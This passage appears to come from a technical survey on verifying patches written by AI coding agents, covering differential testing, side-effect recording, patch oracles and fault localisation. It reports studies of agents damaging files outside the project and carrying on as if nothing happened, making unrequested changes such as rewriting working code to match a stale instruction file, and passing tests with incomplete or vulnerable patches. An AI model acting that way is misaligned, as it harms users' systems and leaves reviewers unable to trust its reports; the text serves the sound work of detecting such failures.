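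AutoPatchBench first checks that a patch builds and stops the original crash. It then fuzzes the patched program for another ten minutes and compares the patch with the developers' fix on a range of inputs. The two patches may edit different functions, so the benchmark finds a function whose calls lead to both edits and uses a debugger to compare arguments, local variables and return values there.

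The comparison runs each input three times and ignores values that change between runs. It also ignores fields with "time" or "build" in them, which had caused false alarms. If the original and patched programs both time out, it treats them as equivalent. Sometimes the triggering input never reaches the point where the debugger should stop, so there is nothing to compare.

Meta tried a simple repair tool with several models that are now old. About 60 per cent of the attempts stopped the crash, but only 5 to 11 per cent passed every check. Security experts then examined 44 patches that had survived the extra fuzzing, all written by one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison had accepted all five correct patches and rejected 32 of the 39 wrong ones. This would save reviewers a lot of work, but seven of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong.

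Shen, Li and colleagues point out that two programs can behave alike without going through the same intermediate states, so AutoPatchBench may reject good patches. Meta's sample contains only five correct patches, too few to show how often this happens. To avoid this problem, PatchBench compares the program's final state after processing the input. It also compares patches with a reference fix rather than with the vulnerable program. An agent's patch to mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, illustrates why.

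When a Ruby method call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler has to pack them into an array. For one kind of call, the compiler got the limit wrong and left the arguments unpacked. The code that later read them treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array.

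The agent's patch stops the reported crash but leaves the compiler's mistake in place. If the first argument is an array, the check succeeds and the method silently works with the wrong arguments. The old program had the same fault, so comparing the two versions on such an input would show no change. Comparing the agent's patch with the developers' fix can reveal the fault. The agent's patch has the same weakness as Patch B.

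PatchBench looks for incomplete fixes by fuzzing around the triggering input to find other inputs that cause the same crash. These inputs need no reference output, because a patched program should never crash on them. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 per cent of 213 tasks, but stopped all the related crashes in only 81.7 per cent. It passed the checks on ordinary behaviour in 70.9 per cent of tasks, and every check in 59.2 per cent. Unlike DeepDiff's mutated patches, these came from real agents, and both missing and unwanted changes were common.

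When there is no reference fix, as with an everyday issue, the patched program can only be compared with the old program, which contains mistakes.

### When the comparison finds nothing

Two versions of a program may agree on every input a tool tries only because none of those inputs exposes a difference. Hu and colleagues compared the old and new versions for 439 pull requests to four Python projects. An earlier tool, Testora, found a divergence in 251 of them, and in 277 when it generated almost five times as many tests. A newer tool, DiffTestGen, found divergences in 350 with far fewer tests, mainly by telling the language model how to reach the changed function from the project's public functions. It also told the model which changed lines the tests had not yet run.

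One of these pull requests added a single line to Keras, a machine-learning library. Every test Testora generated for it stopped with an import error before reaching the new line. The old and new versions failed in the same way, so the comparison found no difference, although it had not tested the change.

Before relying on such a result, a reviewer should at least check that the inputs ran the changed code. Even then, the result is weak evidence, as "8080" showed for Patch A. DeepDiff's altered triggering inputs produced no divergence for 90 per cent of the wrong patches, but better inputs exposed most of those patches.

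A single witness input is much stronger evidence. Once the tool has repeated the runs and reproduced the difference, the witness proves that the patch changed the program's behaviour. The reviewer can rerun it and answer a specific question, such as whether "0" should now raise an error.

Companies can use witness inputs in the form of tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) uses the term "weak catch" for a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Meta was already producing such tests by accident while generating tests to protect existing behaviour. Its system discarded them because a failing test can't be added to the project.

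The catch is "weak" because the change may be exactly what the developer wanted. Hu and colleagues used a language model to look for mistakes in the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a divergence. The model flagged seven, and five were real bugs. Wu and colleagues consider a difference most informative when the program should accept the input and the requirement determines the right result. The input "0" meets both conditions, because 0 is a valid port and the issue is only a request to make negative ports fail.

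Finding no divergence also gives no evidence about behaviour that the tool doesn't observe, such as the file write in one variant of Patch C.

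## Side effects that a return value does not show

A side effect is anything a run changes or consumes besides its return value, such as a file it writes or extra time it takes. Comparing two versions misses any side effect that the tool doesn't observe, like the file write in one variant of Patch C, so what to record depends on the kind of effect.

| Side effect | What ordinary tests see | What a recording can add | What can still escape |
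|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state | Only what an assertion reads | The state of objects after the call | Objects the tool doesn't inspect |
| Files and databases | The files or rows a test expects | System calls, or copies made before and after | Rows changed on a remote server |
| Network calls | Often nothing, because a stand-in answers | Connections and the amount of data sent | The content, if the program encrypts it |
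| New dependencies | Nothing, if the package is installed | Files that the program opens to load code | Packages that load only on untested paths |
| Time and memory | At most a timeout | Instruction counts and peak memory | Costs that appear only on large inputs |
| Weakened security | Results on harmless inputs | Risky operations, such as starting a shell | Attacks that nobody tried |

### A cache that is never cleared

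Suppose an agent fixes parse_port correctly but also tries to speed it up by remembering earlier results. Call this Patch D:

```
    cache = {}

    def parse_port(s):
1       s = s.strip()
1a      if s in cache:
1b          return cache[s]
2       if s == "":
3           return 80
4       n = int(s)
5       if n < 0 or n > 65535:
6           raise ValueError(s)
6a      cache[s] = n
7       return n
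```

Patch D gives the same result as Patch C for every string, but the dictionary persists between calls and nothing removes its entries. It can hold more entries than the 65,536 valid ports, because "80", "080" and "0080" are separate entries for the same port. A server that parses strings from untrusted sources could slowly run out of memory.

| What the tool records | Patch C | Patch D |
|---|---|---|
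| Return value for "8080" | 8080 | 8080 |
| Local variables | s, n | s, n |
| File and network calls | none | none |
| Module's objects after the call | unchanged | new entry in cache |
| Memory over a million different strings | steady | keeps rising |

Inspecting the module's objects is the quickest way to find the problem, and it identifies the dictionary responsible. A memory counter works even when nobody knows where to look, but it needs a long run with many different strings.

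The four tests leave just one entry in the cache because the function doesn't store errors or the default port. If each test runs in a fresh process, even that entry disappears before the next test.

Running a test repeatedly in one process can expose some leftover state. Peng, Hu and colleagues did this to measure the speed of patches in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026). Some tests passed once but failed on repetition because earlier runs had left behind database rows, cached values, files or server threads. This happened with the developers' own patches, so a reviewer would need to check whether the old version also fails on repetition. Repetition wouldn't expose Patch D, since parsing "8080" a thousand times still leaves one entry.

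Now suppose the cache is on a separate server that several programs share. Tests often replace such a server with a mock, an object that imitates it. The mock accepts every write and is discarded when the test ends, so the test never fills the real server's memory.

Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects configured for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Hora and Robbes didn't measure whether the mocks caused tests to miss more faults.

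### Finding the program's own file and network activity

A system-call trace of a test includes the test's preparation, such as filling a database or creating temporary files. Peng and colleagues isolated the test itself by writing a marker line to the error stream just before and after it, then examining only the system calls between the markers. Of the 545 tests they examined this way, 206 used files or the network. In general-purpose projects such as Django, this activity usually came from the test's own preparation rather than from the behaviour it checked.

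Running the same test on the old and new versions helps to separate the patch's side effects from those of the test's setup, since the setup should be the same in both runs. Pass-to-pass tests suit this better than fail-to-pass tests, because the old version may fail a fail-to-pass test before it reaches the later writes.

A system-call trace also does not show which rows changed in a remote database. It shows data being sent to the server, but encryption hides the content. To find out what changed, a tool needs the database's query log or copies of the data from before and after the run.

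### Dependencies, time and memory

One of the tasks in Peng and colleagues' study comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. Its function minversion checks whether an installed package is recent enough. The developers had removed a heavy package, pkg_resources, which cut Astropy's import time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. They had also removed a step that cleans up version strings, so the function crashed when it compared "0.12dev" with "0.12.2". Their fix restored that step. Four models' patches passed the same test, but three of them brought pkg_resources back:

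| Patch by | Method | Instructions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, DeepSeek V4 Pro | restore the clean-up step | 48.8 billion | 3.97 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | use pkg_resources if the comparison fails | 64.9 billion | 5.49 s |
| GPT-5.6, Qwen 3.8 Max | always use pkg_resources | 103.4 billion | 9.15 s |

These figures cover many repetitions, so a user would hardly notice the difference in a single call. The measurements also began after a warm-up, so they left out the import delay the developers had wanted to avoid. The slower comparisons were only indirect evidence of the dependency, and someone still had to read the patches to find it. A trace of the files the program opened to load code would have shown it directly.

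Large slowdowns were uncommon. The study compared test-passing patches on 262 tasks, running each patch in five separate processes. Patches for the same task differed detectably in instruction count on 42 per cent of tasks and in running time on 35 per cent. But the typical spread in instruction counts was about 0.2 per cent, and the models' patches averaged between 99.0 and 100.5 per cent of the developers' count. These results are reassuring about ordinary computation, but they are weaker evidence about programs that spend their time on files or the network, because Peng and colleagues excluded those tests. Tests written to check correctness may also use inputs too small to expose a slow algorithm.

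A model's patch can slow a program down even when the task is to make it faster. *SWE-Opt* (2026) measures how optimisation patches affect running time and peak memory. Most of the patches that kept the program correct made no difference beyond measurement noise, and in one setting GPT-5.2's patches caused a net slowdown, to 0.69 times the original speed.

### Weakened security

A patch can leave a program open to attack without affecting its results on ordinary inputs. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair code that passed outside input to a shell, a program that runs text as commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the shell call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. A system-call trace would show the program starting a shell even on those inputs, so a reviewer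 would know where to try a hostile input.

Across 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, Bai and colleagues confirmed that 170 patches passed the functional checks but were vulnerable. In 30.6 per cent of these, the agent had introduced a new weakness. In the rest, it had left out a necessary protection or added an inadequate one. All the systems used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on tasks chosen for their security risks, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday issues.

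Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) gave Llama 3.3 about 21,000 ordinary SWE-bench issues, along with the files that the developers had changed to fix each one. Three static analysers, which look for dangerous patterns without running the code, scanned the files before and after each patch. If at least two analysers reported new problems in the same file, a researcher checked the findings by hand. This confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in Llama's patches and 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues.

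The difference is large, but it depends heavily on the two-analyser rule. Without it, the analysers raised almost as many alerts about the developers' patches (1,398) as about Llama's (1,440). Sajadi and colleagues rechecked 60 alerts that the rule had discarded and found six real weaknesses, four of them in developers' patches. Vulnerable patches were also rare. Llama produced them for 131 issues, or 0.6 per cent.

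For agents, the study used published patches for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set:

| Source | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without an agent | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

Three issues account for 35 of OpenHands's 44 vulnerabilities. In one Django patch, OpenHands bypassed the framework's query builder and inserted field names directly into the text of a database query. A field name containing database commands could then change what the query did. A query log would help here because it would show the inserted names even when they were harmless.

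The agents in the table used old models and resolved only 22 to 34 per cent of the issues. The study counted vulnerabilities even in patches that failed their tests, so a reviewer might have rejected some of these patches anyway.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that passing a security test, like passing other tests, doesn't prove that a patch is safe.

Security patches can break other behaviour. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested agents on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They rebuilt each program, ran the known attack ten times, and ran the existing tests, then the tests the developers had written for their own fix. The agent's patches with Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the attack in 90.2 per cent of cases and passed the existing tests in 94.6 per cent, but passed the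 developers' new tests in only 60.7 per cent.

In one case, PHP's range function crashed on the input range(9.9, []). A defensive patch could stop the crash by raising an error whenever either argument is not a string. That patch passes the existing tests but also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. A test with this input would have caught the fault from the function's result alone. Some of the other failing patches may be acceptable despite differing from the developers' design.

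### Code that the tests do not need

Another way to look for unwanted effects is to remove parts of a patch. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split patches into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

In 6,728 successful agent patches for SWE-bench Verified, written by 18 models through GitHub's Copilot CLI, an average of 11 per cent of the code blocks in each patch were unneeded, compared with almost 14 per cent in the developers' patches. Extra calls to the changed code, written by a language model, showed that 89 per cent of the agents' unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on a nearby input.

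"Unneeded" here means only that the tests still passed without the block. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which does not count a block as unneeded if it makes the same behavioural change as the developers' patch. By that measure, agents left more unneeded code than developers did. This comparison favours the developers, since it uses their patches as the reference.

Patch D shows how reverting a patch block by block can mislead. The method would flag lines 1a and 1b, which read the cache. But it merges changes separated by one unchanged line, so it would treat line 6a as part of the fix on line 5 and keep it. Removing only the flagged lines would leave a dictionary that the program fills and never reads.

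Agents can also make much larger unrequested changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an outdated instruction file. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

### Declaring which effects are allowed

A recorded side effect isn't necessarily a fault. If the issue had asked for a log of every port, Patch C would need the file write. A reviewer therefore needs a statement of which effects the request allows.

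Let E(P, x) be the set of effects that a tool records when program P runs on input x, and let A be the set of allowed new effects. The effects to investigate are those that are in the patched version V′ but neither in the old version V nor in A:

(E(V′, x) ∖ E(V, x)) ∖ A

For the negative-port issue, A could be empty, because the fix does not need to change anything outside the function. Patch D's new cache entry would then need an explanation. In the Astropy example, a rule against new dependencies would have flagged patches from three of the four models. The reviewer should also check for effects that have disappeared, such as an entry in a security log.

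The description of an allowed effect may need more detail than "writes to disk". Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, give the example of a generated disk driver. For each write, their specification takes the disk address, length and data source from the operating system's request. The driver chooses only which free queue slot to use. If the system asks for a write to blocks 100 to 107 and the driver proposes block 200, a separate trusted program rejects the write before anything reaches the disk. Block 200 is a valid address, so the mistake can be detected only by comparing the proposed write with the request. Hu and colleagues propose this design but have not built or measured such a system.

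The tool must also record effects at the same level as the rule, because a low-level write to a directory's disk block could be part of creating, removing or renaming a directory, or it could be corruption. If the rule is "may create one directory", the tool should record directory operations. The variable writes that DeepDiff records would also be at the wrong level for this rule.

Sometimes a patch should have a wider effect than its tests require. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a program called CronTab work under Python 3. Its patch passed the tests for that task and the next one, but fixed only the symptoms the tests exposed. On a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because code elsewhere in the module used undefined names. The developers' version had an alias that covered this code.

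### What the agent did while working

An agent causes side effects of its own when it installs packages, writes temporary scripts or changes settings. These are separate from the effects of the patched program, but they can distort a check. If the agent installs a package that its patch imports, the tests may pass on the agent's machine and fail on machines without the package.

Leftover files can also end up in the patch. Of the 195 OpenHands findings that Sajadi and colleagues checked by hand, 12 were in test files, 35 in scripts for reproducing the issue, and 75 in packages or tools the agent left in the repository. They excluded all of these from their count of 44.

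*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects by comparing files before and after an agent's work and having a language model judge the agent's logs. On tasks that only required running or testing a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53 per cent of cases. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28 per cent and left unrequested files in 79 per cent. Both models are old, and some of the files may have been harmless test scripts.

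The agent's own account is a poor record of these effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents damaging files, and 42 per cent of the reports involved harm outside the project. In 68 per cent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Monitoring from outside the agent avoids relying on its account. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for observing the Linux kernel, and links the agent's exchanges with its language model to their effects on the machine.

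A reviewer can record the patched program's effects alone by applying the patch to a clean copy of the project in a fresh environment and running the old version in a separate, identical environment. The program should run long enough, and on varied enough inputs, for something like Patch D's cache to grow.

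## Telling intended changes from unintended ones

Recording both versions of a program shows what a patch changed, but even a very detailed recording doesn't show whether anyone wanted the change. Suppose a checker receives both versions of parse_port and their traces, but not the user's request. Its verdict on Patch A's treatment of "0" must be the same whatever the user asked for, so if the change is right under one request and wrong under another, the checker will be wrong in one of those cases.

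| Request | Patch A makes "0" raise a ValueError |
|---|---|
| "Negative ports should raise ValueError" | regression |
| "Negative ports and port 0 should raise ValueError" | repair |
| "Invalid ports should raise ValueError" | unclear |

The actual issue says "negative", and zero isn't negative, so Patch A has broken something. This conclusion also assumes that someone who asks for one change wants everything else left alone, which is usually reasonable.

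If the issue had said "invalid ports", its text would not show whether the user wanted parse_port to reject "0", because port 0 is valid for requesting a free port but not for connecting to another computer. A reviewer who checked how the rest of the program uses parse_port would find the code that relies on "0". That is good evidence for keeping the old behaviour, but not proof, since the user may have filed the issue because of that code.

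*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes two changes to the scientific library SciPy that show the same difficulty in a real project. After one pull request, a function that estimates entropy returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same data. The pull request was only meant to add support for more types of array, so this was a regression, and the developers later fixed it. Another pull request changed the last few digits of a different function's result, which was intended because its purpose was to improve that function's precision. If the stated purpose of the first pull request had been to correct the entropy formula, the change to 2.5285 might have been a repair.

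### Patch specifications

A full specification of a large program can take experts years to write. *Patch Specifications via Product Programs* (Cadar, Schemmel and Sharma, 2023) proposes specifying only the patch instead. The developer who makes the change is well placed to write this specification, and can describe as much or as little of the change as seems useful.

Their introductory example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers but starts the sequence in the wrong place:

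| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| After the patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The patch should shift the sequence one place to the right, so the developer can write

F_new(n) = F_old(n − 1)

This doesn't cover n = 0, but it would catch most mistakes in the patch without requiring a definition of the Fibonacci numbers.

To check such a rule, a tool needs access to both versions at once. Cadar and colleagues use a product program, which merges the two versions into one and renames the old version's variables so that they don't clash with the new ones. The rule then becomes an ordinary assertion, and existing testing tools can search for an input that violates it.

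They tried this on three patches to GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. One patch to the ls command was a refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour. The specification therefore needed little more than an assertion that the computed file path stayed the same. Two testing tools found inputs that violated this assertion. The fault had originally gone unnoticed until a user reported it after an official release.

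Even an assertion that nothing changes can need interpretation. After the developers' fix, the tools still found a divergence, because the original version produced the path /x//a and the fixed version produced /x/a. Cadar and colleagues thought this difference harmless but recommended documenting it. If the change was intentional, the assertion would have to treat different spellings of the same path as equal.

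A patch to the expr command added an error for numbers too large or too small to store. Cadar and colleagues didn't specify when the error should occur, because an assertion that did so would have repeated the patch's logic, and probably any mistake in it. They required only that the patch leave the result unchanged whenever there was no error. This was enough to expose a fault with negative numbers.

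These examples come from a collection of patches chosen for research on regressions, and the researchers wrote the specifications themselves. The experiment shows that short specifications can catch real faults, but it doesn't show that busy developers would think to write the right ones. Cadar and colleagues left open whether a tool could build product programs automatically for large projects. They have since developed *P³* (2025), a framework for automated reasoning about patches with product programs.

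Le-Cong and colleagues reduce a patch specification to a patch oracle, which checks the relation between the versions only on chosen inputs. It has three kinds of assertion. A preserved-behaviour assertion requires both versions to do the same thing, a changed-behaviour assertion describes how they should differ, and a new-behaviour assertion covers functionality that the old version lacked. The negative-port issue needs only two kinds:

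| Kind | Assertion | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | "0" gives 0 before and after | fails | holds | holds |
| Changed | "-2" gives −2 before and a ValueError after | holds | fails | holds |

A new-behaviour assertion would be useful if the issue had also asked for an optional argument that sets the default port. The old function doesn't accept that argument, so there would be nothing to compare the new result with.

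### Testora

Pradel's tool, Testora, first looks for differences in behaviour, then considers whether they were intended. It skips pull requests that change only documentation or tests, and those that edit more than three main source files. For the rest, it gives a language model the edits and the names of the changed functions, and asks for short example programs that might reveal a difference. It does this twice, with slightly different versions of the edits, and each time asks for ten normal uses and ten unusual ones.

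Testora then runs up to 40 of these programs on both versions and compares what they print. If a program fails with an error on both versions, Testora discards it because it probably misuses the library. It repeats the remaining runs to remove random differences, and shortens each program by deleting lines from the end as long as the outputs still differ.

Finally, a language model receives the example, both outputs, the edits, the documentation of the functions involved, and the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It answers five questions:

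- Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or formatting?
- Is it likely to be random?
- Does the example use only the library's public functions?
- Does it pass inputs that the documentation allows?
- Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports the difference only if it is noteworthy, repeatable, reached through public functions with permitted inputs, and unintended.

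Testora found 19 regressions in four large Python projects. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight by March 2025. Testora also found 11 pull requests that unintentionally fixed a bug. For example, one meant to make a pandas function faster also stopped it from crashing on missing values.

The final step makes many mistakes. Pradel tested it on 164 divergences that he had labelled by hand, 25 of them unintended. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 60 per cent of the unintended divergences, and 58 per cent of its warnings were correct, which means about 15 caught, 10 missed and 11 false alarms. When the model answered only the question about intent, it caught 91 per cent, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. The other four questions therefore remove most of the false alarms, but also cause the step to miss more unintended divergences.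 Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

### PatchGuru and the file URL

Instead, PatchGuru, from Le-Cong and colleagues, first writes a patch oracle from the text of the pull request, then runs both versions of the code to check whether they satisfy it.

Their main example comes from Marshmallow, a Python library for converting and checking data. Its URL validator rejected file URLs without a host name, such as file:///var/storage/somefile.zip, and a user filed an issue about this. The pull request's description says only that file URLs need special handling because host names are optional. PatchGuru follows the link to the issue, where it finds the example URL, and has a language model keep only the parts relevant to the change.

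It then gives the model this text and the code around the changed function, and asks for assertions with test inputs. The model produced three:

- Both versions accept an ordinary valid URL.
- Both versions reject an invalid URL.
- The old version rejects a file URL without a host, and the new version accepts it.

PatchGuru puts the old and new functions in a small comparison program and runs the assertions. Here all three held, so it prompted the model to broaden them and try unusual cases. The model added the same kind of URL with the scheme in capitals, FILE:///etc/passwd. The new version rejected it, and the assertion failed.

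A failed assertion may also mean that the assertion is wrong, so the model reviews the failure before PatchGuru issues a warning. In this case, the model classified the patch as contradicting the purpose of the pull request. That conclusion went beyond the text of the issue, which doesn't mention capital letters, but the project's developers confirmed the bug.

Testora could not have found it, because both versions reject the URL in capitals and so there is no difference to classify. PatchGuru found it because a changed-behaviour assertion fails when a promised change doesn't happen. The assertion about "-2" in the table above exposes Patch B in the same way.

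#### Results on 400 pull requests

Le-Cong and colleagues ran both tools with GPT-5 mini on 400 merged pull requests from the four projects that Pradel had used:

| | PatchGuru | Testora |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 39 | 22 |
| Correct warnings | 24 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. PatchGuru's 24 correct warnings include 12 bugs that were new to the developers, who confirmed all 12 and had fixed 11 when the paper appeared. In seven other cases, the new behaviour was desirable and the description was wrong. Testora found five bugs that PatchGuru missed, so the two tools are complementary.

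The review step filters out many false warnings. Without it, PatchGuru would have raised 195 warnings to find an estimated 25 bugs. Broadening the assertions also helps, since the first version of each oracle led to only 12 of the 24 correct warnings.

Eight of the 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, such as values that the function's callers would never pass. In three, the assertion was wrong. One pull request specified how pandas should print an empty frozenset, a type of unchangeable set. The model interpreted the request correctly but treated Python's usual form as the right one, so it reported the requested behaviour as a fault.

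Le-Cong and colleagues also ran the code review feature of OpenAI's Codex with the same model. On the 24 pull requests where PatchGuru had found a problem, Codex missed 12 of the problems. This comparison favours PatchGuru because it includes only pull requests where PatchGuru had succeeded. On 40 other pull requests, Codex raised 23 warnings, of which only two were right. Both were bugs in pull requests where PatchGuru had found none, which suggests that PatchGuru misses quite a few.

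PatchGuru takes 8.9 minutes per pull request and costs about $0.07, which most projects can afford. Its narrow scope is a more serious limit. It handles only pull requests that change exactly one function, and even then it failed to produce a working oracle for 64 of the 400. It also assumes that the old function is correct apart from what the pull request is meant to change. If an assertion about the old version fails, PatchGuru corrects the assertion, so it may preserve an old mistake that nobody has reported.

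*DIVE* extends PatchGuru with a more thorough search for divergences. When the patch oracle finds no fault, DIVE spends up to five minutes trying inputs that reach the changed code. It groups the divergences, reduces each to a small example, reruns it three times to remove random differences, and asks a model to classify up to eight groups. This could catch unwanted changes that the first set of assertions didn't cover. DIVE has the same one-function limit as PatchGuru. Its developers have released the code and a list of 703 pull requests for testing it, but no results.

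### Opposite tests for the same divergence

A test generator has to decide which version's behaviour to treat as correct. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) chooses the new version. Its agent reads the edits but not the issue, and writes fail-to-pass tests. A checking tool runs each test on both versions and returns feedback on what to improve. With GPT-5 mini, the agent produced at least one fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 SWE-bench Verified tasks (89.9 per cent).

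For Patch A, such an agent could write a test that requires "0" to raise a ValueError. The test would fail before the patch and pass afterwards, so it would count as a success. Haratian and colleagues state that this measure shows whether a test is sensitive to the change, not whether the change is correct. They used the developers' own patches, and human raters gave a sample of the tests 4.54 out of 5 for checking behaviour that matters. The tests can help protect a patch that someone has already accepted, but they can't help anyone decide whether to accept it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* calls this problem the "Regression Only Trap", in which every test must pass on the current version, so no test can reveal a bug in it.

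Meta's catching tests treat the old version as correct. For Patch A, one such test could require "0" to return 0. It would pass before the patch and fail afterwards, which makes it a weak catch. It becomes a strong catch only if the test is right to fail. Both tests record the same divergence, and rerunning them can't show which one to keep.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes two ways of producing weak catches for changes that Meta's systems classify as high-risk. The simpler one treats the change as a planted fault and generates tests to detect it. The other uses a language model to infer what the change is for and how an attempt to make it could go wrong. The model then writes a faulty variant of the old program for each risk, and writes tests that pass on the old program but fail on a variant. Any of these tests that also fails on the real change is a weak catch.

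For parse_port, one risk might be that the new check also rejects zero. A test for that variant would expose Patch A.

The method that considers intent and risks produced a weak catch for 7.9 per cent of changes, compared with 4.0 per cent for the simpler method. Tests generated without knowledge of the change caught between 1.6 and 3.6 per cent. The study covers 22,126 tests, of which 231 were weak catches.

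Most weak catches are false alarms, so Meta uses automatic assessors to score them. One assessor applies fixed rules, such as giving a low score when the test's own mock is broken and a higher one when a value has switched from true to false without an obvious reason in the edits. The others use language models, including an ensemble of models from three companies. On 600 weak catches, discarding those the language models scored lowest cut human reviewers' work by about 70 per cent.

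Meta's researchers believe they lost no real bugs this way. They also report that the models were over 98 per cent precise in identifying false alarms, but acknowledge that this means little, because labelling every catch a false alarm would also score highly. They also compared scores for changes that reviewers had accepted with scores for those rejected or abandoned. For tests from the simpler method, five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. For tests based on intent and risks, only one did.

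The researchers then asked 41 engineers about the most promising catches. Eight were strong catches, and four of those would have led to serious failures in production. The other 33 were false alarms. About one in five were therefore strong catches, but all of them had already passed the screening, so the rate is probably much lower for weak catches in general.

### When a model supplies the oracle

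In all these tools, a language model decides what the program should do, so one might object that they only move the problem. The model may misinterpret the request, as happened in some of PatchGuru's false alarms, and model-written tests are sometimes defective.

More seriously, the checker may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the patch. Suppose the agent and the checker each misread 10 issues in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they will both misread only about one issue. If they are the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may misread the same ten, and the checker will then approve all ten resulting patches. Neither Pradel nor Le-Cong and colleagues measured how often this happens.

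Running the code removes some shared errors but not others. Codex and PatchGuru used the same model, yet PatchGuru found 12 bugs that Codex had missed, probably in part because it ran the code instead of only reading it. But if the agent and the checker both treat zero as "negative", the checker will assert that "0" should now raise an error, and Patch A will satisfy that assertion.

The description of the patch is another weak point, because an agent often writes it. If the agent describes Patch A as "Negative ports now raise ValueError", a checker that relies on the description has reason to question the changed behaviour for "0". If the agent writes "Ports of zero or below now raise ValueError", the same checker should accept that change as intended. The more accurate description makes the fault harder to catch because it presents the agent's misunderstanding as what the user wanted.

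The checker should therefore infer intent from sources that the agent didn't write, such as the user's issue, the existing documentation and tests, and the code that calls the changed function. PatchGuru partly does this by using linked issues and showing the edits to the model that writes the assertions only when it reviews a failure. Testora's classifier receives the edits together with the description, and ADAPT uses the patched code as the specification. A team could be stricter than PatchGuru and have a different company's model write the assertions from the issue alone. Cadar and colleagues' advice that the developer making the change should write the specification needs revising when the developer is an agent, because its specification may contain the same misunderstanding as its patch.

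Another safeguard is that each warning comes with a failing example, which a reviewer can run without relying on the model's reasoning. This protects against false alarms much better than against missed faults, because the reviewer gets no warning when Testora's model wrongly classifies a divergence as intended. Showing reviewers a short list of all divergences, including those classified as intended, would reduce this risk but give them more to read.

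A person still has to decide the unclear cases, and how long this takes depends heavily on how the question is asked. Meta's researchers found that engineers could quickly say whether one specific change in behaviour was expected, without seeing any test code, and that dismissing a false alarm took at most a few minutes. A question about the order of items in a large data structure would take far longer to answer than one about a value that switched from true to false. Short questions about specific changes would also suit DeepDiff's false alarms, many of which came from changes developers had made on purpose. Sarker and Lahiri regard separating these intended changes from regressions as an important remaining challenge.

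At Meta, the engineer who had written the change was asked whether the behaviour was expected. When an agent has written the change, the person who requested it should be asked instead. For Patch A, the question would be: "`parse_port("0")` used to return 0 and now raises a ValueError. Is that expected?" For Patch B, where nothing changed, the question has to be based on a failed assertion: "`parse_port("-2")` still returns −2. Is that expected?" The user can answer either question without reading the patch, but only if a tool or a reviewer has tried that input.

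## How spectrum-based fault localisation ranks code

Suppose the user answers that parse_port("0") should still return 0. Someone adds this as a fifth test, and Patch A fails it. The failure shows that the patch is wrong but not which line caused it. A reader can find the mistake quickly in a seven-line function, but in a large project one failing test may run thousands of lines in many files. Spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) ranks those lines to suggest where to look first.

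### From test results to scores

SBFL starts from a program spectrum, a table of which parts of the program each run executed. The path spectra of Reps and colleagues served to compare runs on different data or of different versions. SBFL instead compares the failing runs of one version with its passing runs. This is the spectrum for Patch A:

| Line | "" | "8080" | "70000" | "-1" | "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
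| 1 `s = s.strip()` | ran | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| 2 `if s == "":` | ran | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| 3 `return 80` | ran | – | – | – | – |
| 4 `n = int(s)` | – | ran | ran | ran | ran |
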